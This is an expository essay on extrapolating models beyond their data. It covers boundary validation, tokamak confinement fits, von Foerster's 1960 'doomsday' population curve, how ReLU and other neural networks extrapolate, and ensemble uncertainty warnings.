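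Christopher Hitchcock and Sober (2004) used overfitting to explain why a theory that predicts new data can deserve more trust than one that only fits existing data. They imagined two scientists, Penny and Annie. Penny forms her theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie forms hers from all the data. If we know nothing about their methods, we have more reason to trust Penny's theory, because a theory that had fitted the noise in the first part would probably have failed on the second. Annie's theory may fit all the data only because it overfits. If we learn that Annie used AIC or some other safeguard against overfitting, Penny's advantage disappears. Annie's theory may even be better, since she used more data to form it.

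So Hitchcock and Sober agree with Mill that the order doesn't matter in itself. It matters as evidence about how a scientist arrived at the theory, which we often don't know.

Their argument works well when all the data come from one range. If Penny correctly predicts points beyond the range of her data, her success is also evidence for her structural assumption, which AIC doesn't test. A wrong but flexible curve can nearly always be adjusted to fit such points once the modeller has them, but it will rarely have predicted them. Correctly predicting these points is therefore much stronger evidence for the true law than fitting them equally closely afterwards.

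### Testing at the edge of the data

In boundary validation, the modeller fits each candidate to the main part of the data and chooses the one with the lowest error at or just past the edge. In 2000 the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and Yi-Min Wang formalised a version for comparing models of behaviour, called the generalization criterion. A researcher estimates each model's parameters in one experimental design and then, without adjusting them, scores the model's predictions for a different design. For example, a researcher could fit models of forgetting to tests within a day of learning, then score their predictions for a test a week later. The method needs no penalty for extra parameters, because the researcher doesn't refit them to the new results.

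Aguilar and colleagues worked out how much such data can help when there are two known candidate laws. Suppose the modeller takes n_V measurements in a strip just past the edge, and let g be the root-mean-square gap between the two laws at those points. Their Proposition 2 concerns the best possible test on the strip, which chooses the law with the lower squared error there. It is correct with probability

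Φ(t_V / 2), where t_V = √n_V · g / σ

This expression has the same form as the limit for tests inside the training range, but it uses the gap in the strip, which can be much larger. It gives an exact success rate instead of an upper limit.

Their Corollary 3 shows how wide a strip is wide enough. Suppose the gap between the laws is at least ru at a distance u past the edge, for some rate r. The average of (ru)² over a strip of width δ is r²δ²/3, so the root-mean-square gap is at least rδ/√3. If ε is the gap inside the training range, a strip of width √3 · ε / r therefore guarantees a gap at least as large outside.

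The gap between the earlier pair of laws was a twentieth of the noise inside the range, so choosing between them with 95% accuracy required about 4,300 points. If they separate past the edge by one standard deviation of the noise per unit of x, the average gap over a strip only 0.09 units wide is already as large as the average over the whole training range. With a strip one unit wide, the gap is 0.58 standard deviations, and 33 points are enough for 95% accuracy.

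### The selection experiment

To compare boundary validation with cross-validation, Aguilar and colleagues generated 200 noisy measurements of sin x between −π and 0. They fitted four candidates by linear regression: a weighted sum of sin x and cos x, a seventh-degree polynomial, a ninth-degree polynomial and a straight line. Five-fold cross-validation used only these 200 measurements, while boundary validation scored the fitted candidates on another 100 measurements between 0 and π. Boundary validation chose the weighted sum of sin x and cos x in all 300 trials. Cross-validation chose it 244 times (81.3%), the seventh-degree polynomial 37 times and the ninth-degree polynomial 19 times.

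Cross-validation's 81% success rate is less encouraging than it looks. Least squares can find polynomials much closer to the sine than the Taylor polynomial is. On this half-wave, a seventh-degree polynomial can stay within about 0.00001 of the sine, while the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01. The data therefore contained almost no evidence against the best polynomials, and cross-validation must have preferred the sine and cosine mainly because they had fewer parameters to fit to the noise. This would also explain why the success rate stayed near 80% when Aguilar and colleagues varied the noise from 0.001 to 1, because more noise raises every candidate's error in the same proportion and leaves their ranking mostly unchanged.

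The comparison also favored boundary validation, which had 100 extra measurements covering a region as wide as the training range. Aguilar and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with narrower strips, keeping the noise the same as in the training data.

| Width of the strip | Share of the training range | Correct choices with 10 points | Correct choices with 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
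| 0.02 | 0.6% | 57% | 66% |
| 0.04 | 1.3% | 60% | 72% |
| 0.08 | 2.5% | 65% | 78% |
| 0.16 | 5.1% | 77% | 90% |
| 0.32 | 10.2% | 91% | 97% |
| 0.64 | 20.4% | 99% | 99% |
| 3.14 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Strips with a width of 0.08 or less did worse than cross-validation, even with 100 points. The minimum width from Corollary 3 was 0.017 here, which was far too narrow in practice. The corollary guarantees a gap between the laws, but that gap may not be detectable in a small, noisy sample.

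The quantity t_V predicted success much better than width, noise or the number of points alone. Across 144 combinations of the three, boundary validation beat cross-validation in all 71 cases with t_V of at least 6, and in only 4 of the other 73. The best test between two known laws would match cross-validation's 81.3% at a t_V of about 1.8. The experiment needed a larger t_V because it chose among four curves whose parameters were estimated from noisy data.

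### Edge data from fusion experiments

Fusion researchers face the same choice with real data. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field, and its energy confinement time measures how well the plasma keeps its heat. Designers of new tokamaks must predict this time for sizes and field strengths beyond those of most existing machines. *Power-law-anchored residual learning for H-mode energy confinement time in tokamaks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several models on 7,546 measurements from 18 machines, with nine inputs such as plasma current, magnetic field and machine radius.

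The models were scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that always predicts the average, and negative for anything worse. On a random split, a traditional power law scored 0.924 and a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (a neural network that learns a curve for each of its connections) scored 0.968, the best result. When the models were trained without measurements from fields above 4 tesla and then tested on those measurements, the power law scored 0.78 and the network averaged −7.7 over ten runs.

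Wang and colleagues combined the two by fitting the power law first and training the network to predict only what was left over. On the random split this hybrid scored 0.967, almost the same as the network alone. To decide how strongly to restrain the network's correction, they set aside the "inner edge" of the training data, for instance the 10% of training measurements with the strongest fields. They fitted the hybrid to the other 90% and chose the setting with the lowest value of

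score = E_val + 0.5 E_edge + max(0, E_edge − E_edge^PL)

Here E_val is the error on a random validation set, E_edge is the error on the inner edge, and E_edge^PL is the power law's error on the inner edge. The last term adds a penalty whenever the hybrid does worse at the edge than the power law alone. The procedure uses no data from the test region, which lies beyond the training range.

At high fields the hybrid scored 0.44, much better than the network but worse than the power law. Wang and colleagues then added a factor that shrinks the correction as inputs get further from the training data, and chose its strength using only the inner-edge error. This raised the score to 0.76 and improved nine of the ten runs. Choosing the strength this way moved the hybrid most of the way back to the power law, which helped because the power law did better on this test.

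For machines with a radius above 3 metres, the same calibration lowered the hybrid's score from 0.64 to 0.60, compared with 0.35 for the power law alone. Results at the inner edge again favoured shrinking the correction strongly, but the correction was useful for the larger machines. Results at the edge of the data are evidence about what will work further out, but they can mislead in either direction.

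In a third test, on spherical tokamaks, every model failed, and even the power law scored −0.34. These machines are shaped more like a cored apple than a doughnut, and their confinement depends differently on the field and the current. Validation of any kind can only rank the candidates a modeller has, and here the training data didn't cover the physics that a good candidate would have needed.

### The costs of boundary validation

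With a fixed data set, boundary validation leaves the points closest to the planned predictions out of the fit. Wang and colleagues limited this drawback by refitting the hybrid to all the training data after choosing the settings. The final model benefits from the edge data, but nobody has tested that fit beyond the range of its training data.

The modeller must also know the direction of extrapolation in advance. When time is the only input, a forecast extrapolates in one direction, but a model with nine inputs can be extrapolated in many, and a curve that does well in one may do badly in another. Wang and colleagues had to repeat the calibration for every direction they tested. Edge data also become less reliable for choosing a model the more they are reused, because someone who tries hundreds of models on the same few points will probably find one that predicts them by luck.

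There is a similar trade-off in extreme value theory, which estimates the chance of events larger than any on record, such as floods. Instead of saving the edge for a test, it fits a curve to the edge alone. Above a high enough threshold u, most common distributions have nearly the same form:

Pr(X > x, given X > u) ≈ (1 + γ(x − u)/s)^(−1/γ)

with only two parameters, s for the scale and γ for how slowly large values become rare. As Engelke and colleagues explain, a statistician fits these to the few observations above the threshold and ignores the rest. A lower threshold gives more data but a worse approximation. This method has an advantage over choosing between arbitrary curves, because a theorem supports the assumed form.

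Validating a curve just beyond the fitted data cannot detect a change in the law that happens further out. The stretch of a metal spring is proportional to the load until the spring reaches its elastic limit, after which it deforms permanently. A modeller who fits loads up to 5 kilograms and validates at 6 will correctly choose a straight line, but the line will be wrong at 50 kilograms if the limit is at 20. The measurements at 6 kilograms extend the range in which the line is known to work by only one kilogram, and many possible laws agree within that range but differ at heavier loads.

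## World population and the 1960 forecast for November 2026

In November 1960, *Science* published *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which forecast that world population would become infinite on or about Friday, 13 November 2026. The paper fitted a curve with three parameters to two thousand years of population estimates, and the curve matched them to within about 7%. When the date arrived, the world had about 8.3 billion people. But the curve had stayed within about 12% of the actual population for forty years after the forecast, and a check in the late 1980s would have given little reason to doubt it.

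### From an assumption about growth to a date

Let N be the number of people and a the growth rate per person, i.e. births minus deaths per person per year. Then

dN/dt = aN

If a is constant, the population grows exponentially, with no upper limit but a finite size at every date. Biologists often assume instead that a falls as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food and are easier prey. This gives the logistic curve, which levels off and fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

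Von Foerster and colleagues made the opposite assumption for humans. People can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population may be better at overcoming the hazards of its environment. They tentatively let the growth rate rise with the population:

a = a₀N^(1/k)

where a₀ and k are constants to estimate from data. Substituting this into the first equation gives dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k). Dividing both sides by N^(1+1/k) and integrating gives

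N^(−1/k) = (a₀/k)(t₀ − t)

The left-hand side falls along a straight line and reaches zero at some date t₀. Since it is a negative power of N, N itself becomes infinite at that date. Solving for N gives the curve

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where K = (k/a₀)^k. When k is 1 the curve is a hyperbola. The population then doubles each time the remaining time halves, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. Von Foerster and colleagues named t₀ "doomsday".

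They found 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, after discarding those that seemed to be copies of one another. Least squares gave

t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years

K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹

k = 0.990 ± 0.009

with a root-mean-square deviation of about 7%. With these values, a population of 1 billion grows by about 0.5% a year, 2 billion by 1.1% and 3 billion by 1.6%.

The decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November, and the 13th was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Newsweek that the choice of day was a joke, and pointed to the forecast's margin of error of five and a half years on either side (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*).

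### Forty years of fairly good forecasts

Putting later years into the formula gives the following forecasts.

| Year | 1960 curve (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Error of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | −12% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | −6% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | +12% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | +55% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | +237% |

Demographers had expected the curve to fail much sooner. In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that events would show it to be unreliable faster than any earlier forecast, according to a *Science* report excerpted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). Instead, the population at first ran ahead of the curve. It passed 5 billion on 11 July 1987, according to BRF's *Weltbevölkerungstag*, more than two years before the curve did. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his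 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern told Newsweek that the equation's accuracy began to falter only around 1993, halfway to the predicted date.

Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that the population growth rate peaked in the 1960s, just after the forecast appeared. Between 1960 and 1975 the population grew by about 35% and the curve by 29%. Between 1975 and 1990 the population grew by 31% and the curve by 40%. By then the growth rate was falling as the population rose, which contradicts the assumption behind the curve. The forecasts of total population still looked good because the curve had started too low and was catching up. It crossed the actual population in the mid-1990s, and even a wrong curve is accurate for a while near such a crossing.

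So the forecast passed a demanding boundary validation, with thirty years of data beyond the fitted range. A modeller who had tested the growth rate instead of the total would have found the problem by the 1980s. Total population responds slowly to a change in the growth law because it includes nearly everyone from the year before.

### Why growth slowed

In the decades before 1960, medicine, sanitation and better food supplies reduced death rates in much of the world while birth rates stayed high, so the growth rate rose. It happened to rise along with the population, as the equation required. Then birth rates fell too. The average number of births per woman was 3.3 in 1990 and is now about 2.3, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*. Cohen told Newsweek that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children".

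The equation has no separate terms for births and deaths, so it could not represent this change. The data up to 1958 also contained little sign of it for the world as a whole. The economist Javier Birchenall, whom Slashdot also quotes, calls the case a warning against extrapolating from "historically exceptional circumstances".

Even in 1960, known birth rates limited how long the curve could hold. In the 1950s there were about 37 births a year for every thousand people. At that rate the population could grow by at most 3.7% a year, even if nobody died. The curve's growth rate, 0.99/(t₀ − t), passes 3.7% in about 2000. After that, the forecast required a higher birth rate than in the 1950s, and soon a far higher one. Some demographers made a similar objection at the time, that the population cannot double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. The birth-rate argument is more useful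 because the curve doesn't break the pregnancy limit until 2025.

### Uncertainty about the parameters and about the law

Overfitting doesn't explain the forecast's failure. With 24 data points and three parameters, the expected fitting loss is 1 − 3/24, or 87.5%, of the noise variance. Correcting for this raises the 7% deviation only to about 7.5%. A penalty for complexity would have made little difference, and the fitted curve would probably have matched randomly held-out data too.

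The forecast's stated error of ± 5.50 years describes how well the data determine t₀ if the population follows this formula. It doesn't account for the possibility that the formula is wrong. The formula must be wrong near t₀, because it gives an infinite population at that date, which is impossible.

Adjusting the parameters doesn't fix the forecast either. If we keep K and k and move t₀ to the late end of the stated range, 2032.37, the curve gives 14.8 billion people for 2020, nearly twice the actual number. Moving t₀ to 2043 reproduces the population of 2020, but the curve then gives only 2.7 billion for 1975, a third too low, and still becomes infinite in 2043.

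Even if we accept the formula, the date may also have been less certain than the stated error suggests. In 2001 Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted curves of the same form to population data up to 2000. They fixed the date of infinite population at 2030, 2040 and 2050 in turn and estimated the exponent k for each. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) reports their results. The last three columns below follow from the formula.

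| Date of infinite population | Exponent k | Growth rate in 1960 | Growth from 1800 to 1960 | Growth from 1960 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.88 | 1.26% | 2.8-fold | 5.5-fold |
| 2040 | 1.01 | 1.26% | 3.0-fold | 4.1-fold |
| 2050 | 1.14 | 1.27% | 3.2-fold | 3.5-fold |

A later date makes the curve less steep and a higher exponent makes it steeper, so the two changes nearly cancel over the period with data. The three curves have almost the same growth rate in 1960 and similar growth over the previous 160 years. Over the next 60 years they diverge considerably, and all of them overshoot the actual 2.6-fold increase. Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, agrees that the later dates allow decent fits to the data up to 2000.

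### Was it only 4% beyond the data?

Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years because they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation. The 4% figure is right in calendar time, since the 69 years from 1958 to 2027 are about 3.5% of 1,958 years.

The 1960 forecast assumes that the growth rate depends on the number of people, so the relevant input is population. The data covered populations up to about 2.9 billion. The forecast for 2020 requires the same relation to hold up to 26.6 billion, nine times the largest population anyone had observed, and the forecast of doomsday in November 2026 requires it to hold for every larger population as well.

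The extrapolation was short in years, but it required more doublings than the entire data set contained. On the fitted curve, the population doubled just under five times in the 1,958 years of the record. The next five doublings were due by late 2024, with infinitely many more in the two years after that.

The two thousand years of data were also weaker support than they seemed. Using current historical estimates, Yakovenko finds that the hyperbola describes population only from about 1700 onwards, and that growth before then followed a different, slower curve. His curve for the earlier period gives about 190 million people at the time of Christ, while the 1960 curve gives 95 million. The 1960 curve typically deviated from its data by only 7%, so the earliest figures in those data must have been far lower than the ones historians use now. By 1700 the two curves agree, at 580 million. If the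 hyperbola applies only to the data since 1700, the extrapolation to 2027 was about 27% as long as the period those data cover.

Von Foerster and colleagues also calculated that Charlemagne could have used the equation to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, using the evidence available in their own times. This shows that the estimated date became more stable as data accumulated. However, these errors are measured against the 1960 estimate, not an actual event. An error of 300 years also makes a large difference to the population estimate. A hyperbola that matches the 1960 curve in the year 800 but becomes infinite 300 years after that curve does gives less than a quarter of its population by 1958.

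### A forecast or a warning

Some readers think that judging the paper as a forecast misses its purpose. The claim in its subtitle, that the population will approach infinity, is conditional on the population growing as it has for two millennia. Shortly after publication, TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect this to happen and was using the equation to draw attention to accelerating growth. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), Luis Rocha recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster. By Rocha's account, von Foerster wanted to show, tongue in cheek, that a model with unchanging rules was hopeless for such a system, and that people should limit population growth before finite resources did.

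The paper's last pages support this reading. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that human ingenuity would keep everyone fed, and that our descendants would instead "be squeezed to death". They therefore proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the population steady, as a thermostat holds a temperature. For the population to stay constant, the birth rate must equal one divided by the average lifespan. In 1960 this meant roughly halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. The measures they listed included legislation and heavy taxes on larger families.

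MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, asks whether von Foerster and his coauthors meant access to birth control or coercion, and finds the paper unclear. He found in the archives a letter to von Foerster from a woman in Nova Scotia, who argued that population growth would soon come under control if women could choose how many children to have. Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly. But in public he never admitted to joking, and he defended the paper vigorously against its critics in *Science*.

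The defence is persuasive about what the authors intended, since they clearly did not expect an infinite number of people. But it doesn't account for their claim of "considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace for at least three more generations, which they supported by pointing to the small deviations from the curve. If the forecast is read as a conditional statement, it was never refuted, because growth did not continue as before. On that reading, though, the 7% deviation was evidence about past growth, and the reader still needed another reason to think growth would continue or stop. Births per woman later fell most of the way to the level the authors recommended.

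### Yakovenko's refit and the current projections

Yakovenko refitted the hyperbola using data up to 2023. He plotted 1/N against time, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that reaches zero on the date when population would become infinite. From about 1800 to 2000, the points lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030, only three years after the date forecast in 1960. After 2000, the points curve away above the line.

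To describe the bend, he borrowed a formula that physicists use when two curves approach each other without crossing:

N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

with C = 2.63 × 10¹¹. Long before 2030 the 32 hardly matters and the formula is nearly the old hyperbola. Close to 2030 the 32 keeps the denominator above zero, so the population peaks instead of becoming infinite. A slightly more detailed version of the formula gives a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion in 2062.

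This fits the data since 1700 well, including the slowdown, and clearly improves on the 1960 curve. The data after 2000 also rule out some alternatives. Sergei Kapitza proposed a curve that levels off without falling, with the largest yearly increase at the date of the former singularity. Yakovenko argues that Kapitza's curve is incompatible with a date of 2030, because the yearly increase had already peaked by about 2000.

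The forecast of a peak in 2030 still depends on the choice of formula. In any formula of this type, the population peaks in the year when the hyperbola would have become infinite, and the decline mirrors the rise. Yakovenko's data contain no decline to check this against. He reports that the formula cannot fit the data after 2000 with a peak in 2040 or 2050, whatever the value of the cutoff, but this result also holds only for his formula.

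The United Nations, by contrast, projects in its medium scenario that the population will grow for about another sixty years and peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, as Foxen (2024) reports in *Growing or shrinking?*. These figures come from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), still the current edition, which puts the chance of a peak within this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. Yakovenko takes such revisions as a sign that the official date will keep moving closer. He adds that a delay of a decade or two would not change his main findings, but the official date is more than five decades after his.

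The latest figures already favour the later peak. In October 2026 the population was around 8.3 billion, according to UN data cited by DeGeurin (2026) in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. This is slightly above the maximum that Yakovenko predicted for 2030, but he fitted World Bank figures, which run a little lower than the UN's, so the small excess alone is not enough to reject his forecast. The growth rate is stronger evidence, as it was for the 1960 curve. Yakovenko's formula gives growth of less than 0.4% a year in 2026, whereas the UN estimates more than twice that. His forecast requires growth to stop within four years.

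## Neural networks beyond the range of their training data

The 1960 population forecast came from a formula that anyone could inspect, and the forecasters knew that it led to an infinite population. With a neural network, nobody specifies in advance how the curve should continue beyond the data. The network's design still determines much of how the curve continues, and for the most common design we can work this out by hand.

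### Why a ReLU network continues in a straight line

A neural network consists of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed function, called the activation function. The most common choice for many years has been the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU unit with a single input x computes max(0, wx + b). Its graph has two straight pieces that meet at a corner, where x = −b/w. A network with one layer of units adds up many such graphs, each multiplied by a weight. Between neighbouring corners every graph is straight, and a sum of straight lines is a straight line, so the output can change slope only at a corner. Adding layers creates more corners, but their number stays finite. Beyond the outermost corner on each side, the output is therefore a straight line.

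Suppose a network fits y = x² from −3 to 3 with straight pieces 0.5 wide, each joining two points on the curve. The piece between x = a and x = b is the line y = (a + b)x − ab. Its height above the curve is

(a + b)x − ab − x² = (x − a)(b − x)

which is largest halfway between a and b, where it equals h²/4 for a piece of width h. For h = 0.5 the largest error is 0.0625, on a curve that rises to 9. The last piece runs from x = 2.5 to x = 3 and has the equation y = 5.5x − 7.5. At x = 30 it gives 157.5, while the true value is 900.

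| Width of the pieces | Largest error from −3 to 3 | Mean squared error from −3 to 3 | Last piece | Prediction at x = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0021 | 5.5x − 7.5 | 157.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.0156 | 0.00013 | 5.75x − 8.25 | 164.25 |
| 0.125 | 0.0039 | 0.000008 | 5.875x − 8.625 | 167.6 |
| Limit of zero width | 0 | 0 | 6x − 9 | 171 |

Halving the width of each piece cuts the largest error fourfold and the mean squared error sixteenfold, but it moves the prediction at x = 30 by only a few units. As the number of pieces grows, the error there approaches 729, because the last piece approaches the tangent to the curve at x = 3.

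Training determines the positions of a network's corners. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted networks of twelve units to x² over the same range. Going from 5 training points to 150 cut the error inside the range from 0.399 to 0.052, although the number of corners in use rose only from 10 to 12. Most of the gain came from better placement. Data between −3 and 3 provide no signal for placing a corner at 10 or 20.

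Networks with other activation functions extrapolate differently. The sigmoid function levels off on both sides, and a sigmoid network that Rocha and colleagues trained on x² flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is standard in language models, levels off on one side and rises on the other. A GELU network usually contains some units that rise to the left and others that rise to the right, so it keeps rising on both sides. Rocha and colleagues' GELU network gave about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, where the true value is 40,000.

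Networks with similar fitting losses can extrapolate very differently depending on their activation functions. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) describes three networks fitted to two years of data on soil consolidation, the slow settling of ground under a load. All three had a root-mean-square error of 2 to 3 mm on those data. Over the next eight years, the error was 104 mm for the ReLU network, whose predictions kept rising in a straight line, and 32 mm for the sigmoid and tanh networks. The sigmoid and tanh predictions were closer because they levelled off, as settling does slow down, but they did so too early.

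### When a straight line is the right continuation

That a ReLU network eventually becomes straight follows from its having finitely many corners. It doesn't tell us how soon this happens, or what the slope will be. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a more precise result. Take any direction v from the origin and move outwards along the points tv as t grows. Then for any further step h,

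f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β_v · h

where the slope β_v depends on the training data and the direction. Getting within ε of this slope requires a distance t of the order of 1/ε. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer in an idealised setting, where the network is infinitely wide and training proceeds in infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the predictions became almost straight just outside the training range, with a straight line explaining more than 99% of their variation.

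The theorem describes points far from the origin. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied test points outside the training data but close to the origin, and found quadratic behaviour there instead.

The theorem allows more than flat planes, because the slope can differ from one direction to another. For example, the function |x₁| + |x₂| is straight along every ray from the origin, and Xu and colleagues found that networks with suitable settings extrapolated it correctly. Networks failed to extrapolate squares, cosines and square roots.

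A ReLU network needs the right training data to extrapolate even a linear law. If all the training inputs are positive, it can fit a line perfectly and still bend at zero, with any slope on the negative side. Ordinary linear regression uses the same slope on both sides. Xu and colleagues proved that the network learns the linear law everywhere, given enough data, if the training inputs lie in every direction from the origin. In theory, 2d well-chosen points are enough for d inputs, such as (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) for two inputs. In their experiments, the error outside the training range was small when the data covered all directions, and much larger when one input was constant or some inputs always had the same sign.

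This result also helps to explain why some networks extrapolate well on problems that are far from linear. One such problem is to find the shortest route through a network of roads. A standard algorithm, Bellman–Ford, stores the shortest known distance d(u) to each junction u and repeatedly updates it:

d(u) = min over neighbours v of [d(v) + w(v, u)]

where w(v, u) is the length of the road from v to u. A graph neural network works in a similar way. It applies a small neural network to the information from each neighbour, then combines the results, usually by adding them. If it takes the minimum instead, the small network only has to learn the sum d(v) + w(v, u), which is linear. If it adds, the small network has to imitate the minimum, which is not linear, and the imitation breaks down outside the training range.

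Xu and colleagues tested both versions on graphs with sizes, shapes and road lengths that were absent from training, and only the version with the minimum extrapolated well. The two versions differed much less on graphs like those in training, so testing on random held-out data would have given little warning of the failure. Xu and colleagues got a similar improvement in predicting the motion of bodies under gravity by supplying the force term from Newton's law as an input. This term adds no information, because it can be computed from the masses and positions already in the input, but it leaves the network only linear steps to learn.

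### An experiment with a radial wave

Xu and colleagues built in the nonlinearity exactly. Rocha and colleagues tried a network whose activation function was merely similar to the law. Their target was a radial chirp, a wave that spreads out from a centre with ripples that get closer together:

f(x, y) = sin(x² + y²)

The training data were 1,200 points in a quarter of a ring, between r = 1 and r = 2.2, where r is the distance from the centre. This region contains one crest, at r = 1.25, and one trough, at r = 2.17. The networks were then tested on new points from the same region, on points at unseen angles, and on points at unseen radii from 2.2 to 4, where the next crests are at 2.80 and 3.76.

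| Activation function | Training loss | Error at unseen radii |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 290 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.33 |
| Sine | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 46 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.10 to 1.31 |

The ranges for the sine networks cover different random starts and initial weight scales. Across these, the sine activation lowered the training loss by a factor of 6 to 116. It also roughly halved the error at unseen radii, but that error was still larger than the height of the wave. A model that always predicted zero would have had an error of at most about 0.7.

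Each sine unit in the first layer produces a wave with evenly spaced crests, whereas the crests of the chirp get closer together. Over a single crest and trough, a sum of such waves can match the chirp almost perfectly. To keep matching it beyond that, later layers would have to combine the waves into something equivalent to x² + y², but the network can reach a low loss on the ring without doing so.

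Rocha and colleagues remark that the configuration with the lowest training loss was one of the worst extrapolators. They must mean among the sine networks, since every sine network did better at unseen radii than the ReLU network. The sine networks' errors differed by less than 20%, which is too little to conclude that a lower loss makes extrapolation worse. The experiment shows only that training loss, which varied eighteenfold among these networks, did not predict which would extrapolate best, and that none of them extrapolated usefully.

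### Warnings from ensembles and from distance

A network's uncertainty may help identify where its predictions are unreliable, even if the loss can't. The usual way to estimate this uncertainty is with an ensemble, a set of networks with the same design but different random starts. Where their predictions differ widely, the user treats the average prediction as uncertain. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), ensembles are the de facto gold standard for this purpose and have consistently done better than approximate Bayesian methods, although the advantage narrows once each network's uncertainty estimates are calibrated.

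As *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out, the method's weakness is that it never compares a new input with the training inputs. It warns only if the networks happen to disagree on the new input. In the example of x², two networks with pieces 0.5 and 0.25 wide would predict 157.5 and 164.25 at x = 30, which differ by less than 7 but are both wrong by more than 700.

Agreement between networks can mislead even within the range of their training data. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) reports on ten networks that predict how a car's bumper beam deforms. Nine of them had almost the same training loss and made nearly identical predictions, but they shared a bias. In one held-out simulation, the true value was inside the ensemble's uncertainty band only 5% of the time.

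A second kind of warning is based on the distance from a new input to the nearest training input. Rocha and colleagues tested both kinds on the distant points of the chirp, which repeats every 2π in the quantity u = x² + y². The training data cover u from 1 to 4.84, and the distant points have u from 4.84 to 16. They divided the distant points into two groups, according to whether someone who knew the period could bring a point back inside the training range by subtracting 2π once or twice, as in the sine experiment. This is possible for u from 7.28 to 11.12 and from 13.57 to 16 (radii from 2.70 to 3.34 and from 3.68 to 4), which included 56.3% of the distant test points.

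| | Settled by the period (56.3%) | Not settled by it (43.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Error of an ensemble of six networks | 4.43 | 4.21 |
| Average disagreement within the ensemble | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Average distance to the nearest training point | 1.16 | 0.82 |

The ensemble did badly on both groups, and its disagreement was at most about a quarter of its error. Both warnings were also stronger for the points that the period settles, because the settled bands include the outermost radii. In a random pair with one point from each group, the settled point is farther from the training data 69% of the time and causes more disagreement 67% of the time. The distance method flagged every distant point as unreliable, which Rocha and colleagues count as a false alarm for the 56.3%.

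The distance warning was correct every time as a warning not to trust the networks, which were wrong by more than 4 on those points, on a wave that stays between −1 and 1. It was a false alarm only if read as a claim that the training data could not answer the question. Neither method could detect that the data did answer it, because neither uses the wave's period. A disagreement of 0.78 on a wave with that range should also have made a careful user suspicious.

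Results from other fields are similar. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, trained networks to predict the energy of carbon atoms in diamond, graphite and graphene. They built ensembles of 100 models in four ways and applied them to simulated crystals that they had compressed or stretched. On held-out data from the training range, the spread of each ensemble's predictions was about as large as their error. As compression took the crystals beyond that range, the spread rose at first, but more slowly than the error, and then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. The same happened with a more modern type of network. The tanh units in the first type level off for extreme inputs, which could make the models agree, but Kurniawan and colleagues found this explained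 only part of the effect. They conclude that the spread can show that a model is extrapolating, but not how far.

The spread of an ensemble's predictions sometimes indicates error better than distance from the training data does. In *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025), the largest error was not at the point farthest from the training data. The ensemble's spread followed the pattern of the errors better than most of the alternatives, whose uncertainty grew with distance. But the spread was too small at the border of the training data, where a user would first need a warning.

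### Networks that fall back on a constant

Networks with many inputs, such as image classifiers, often don't extrapolate in a straight line. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text networks on eight data sets. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions tended towards a constant, close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depended mainly on the constants that each unit adds. The pattern had exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool the network.

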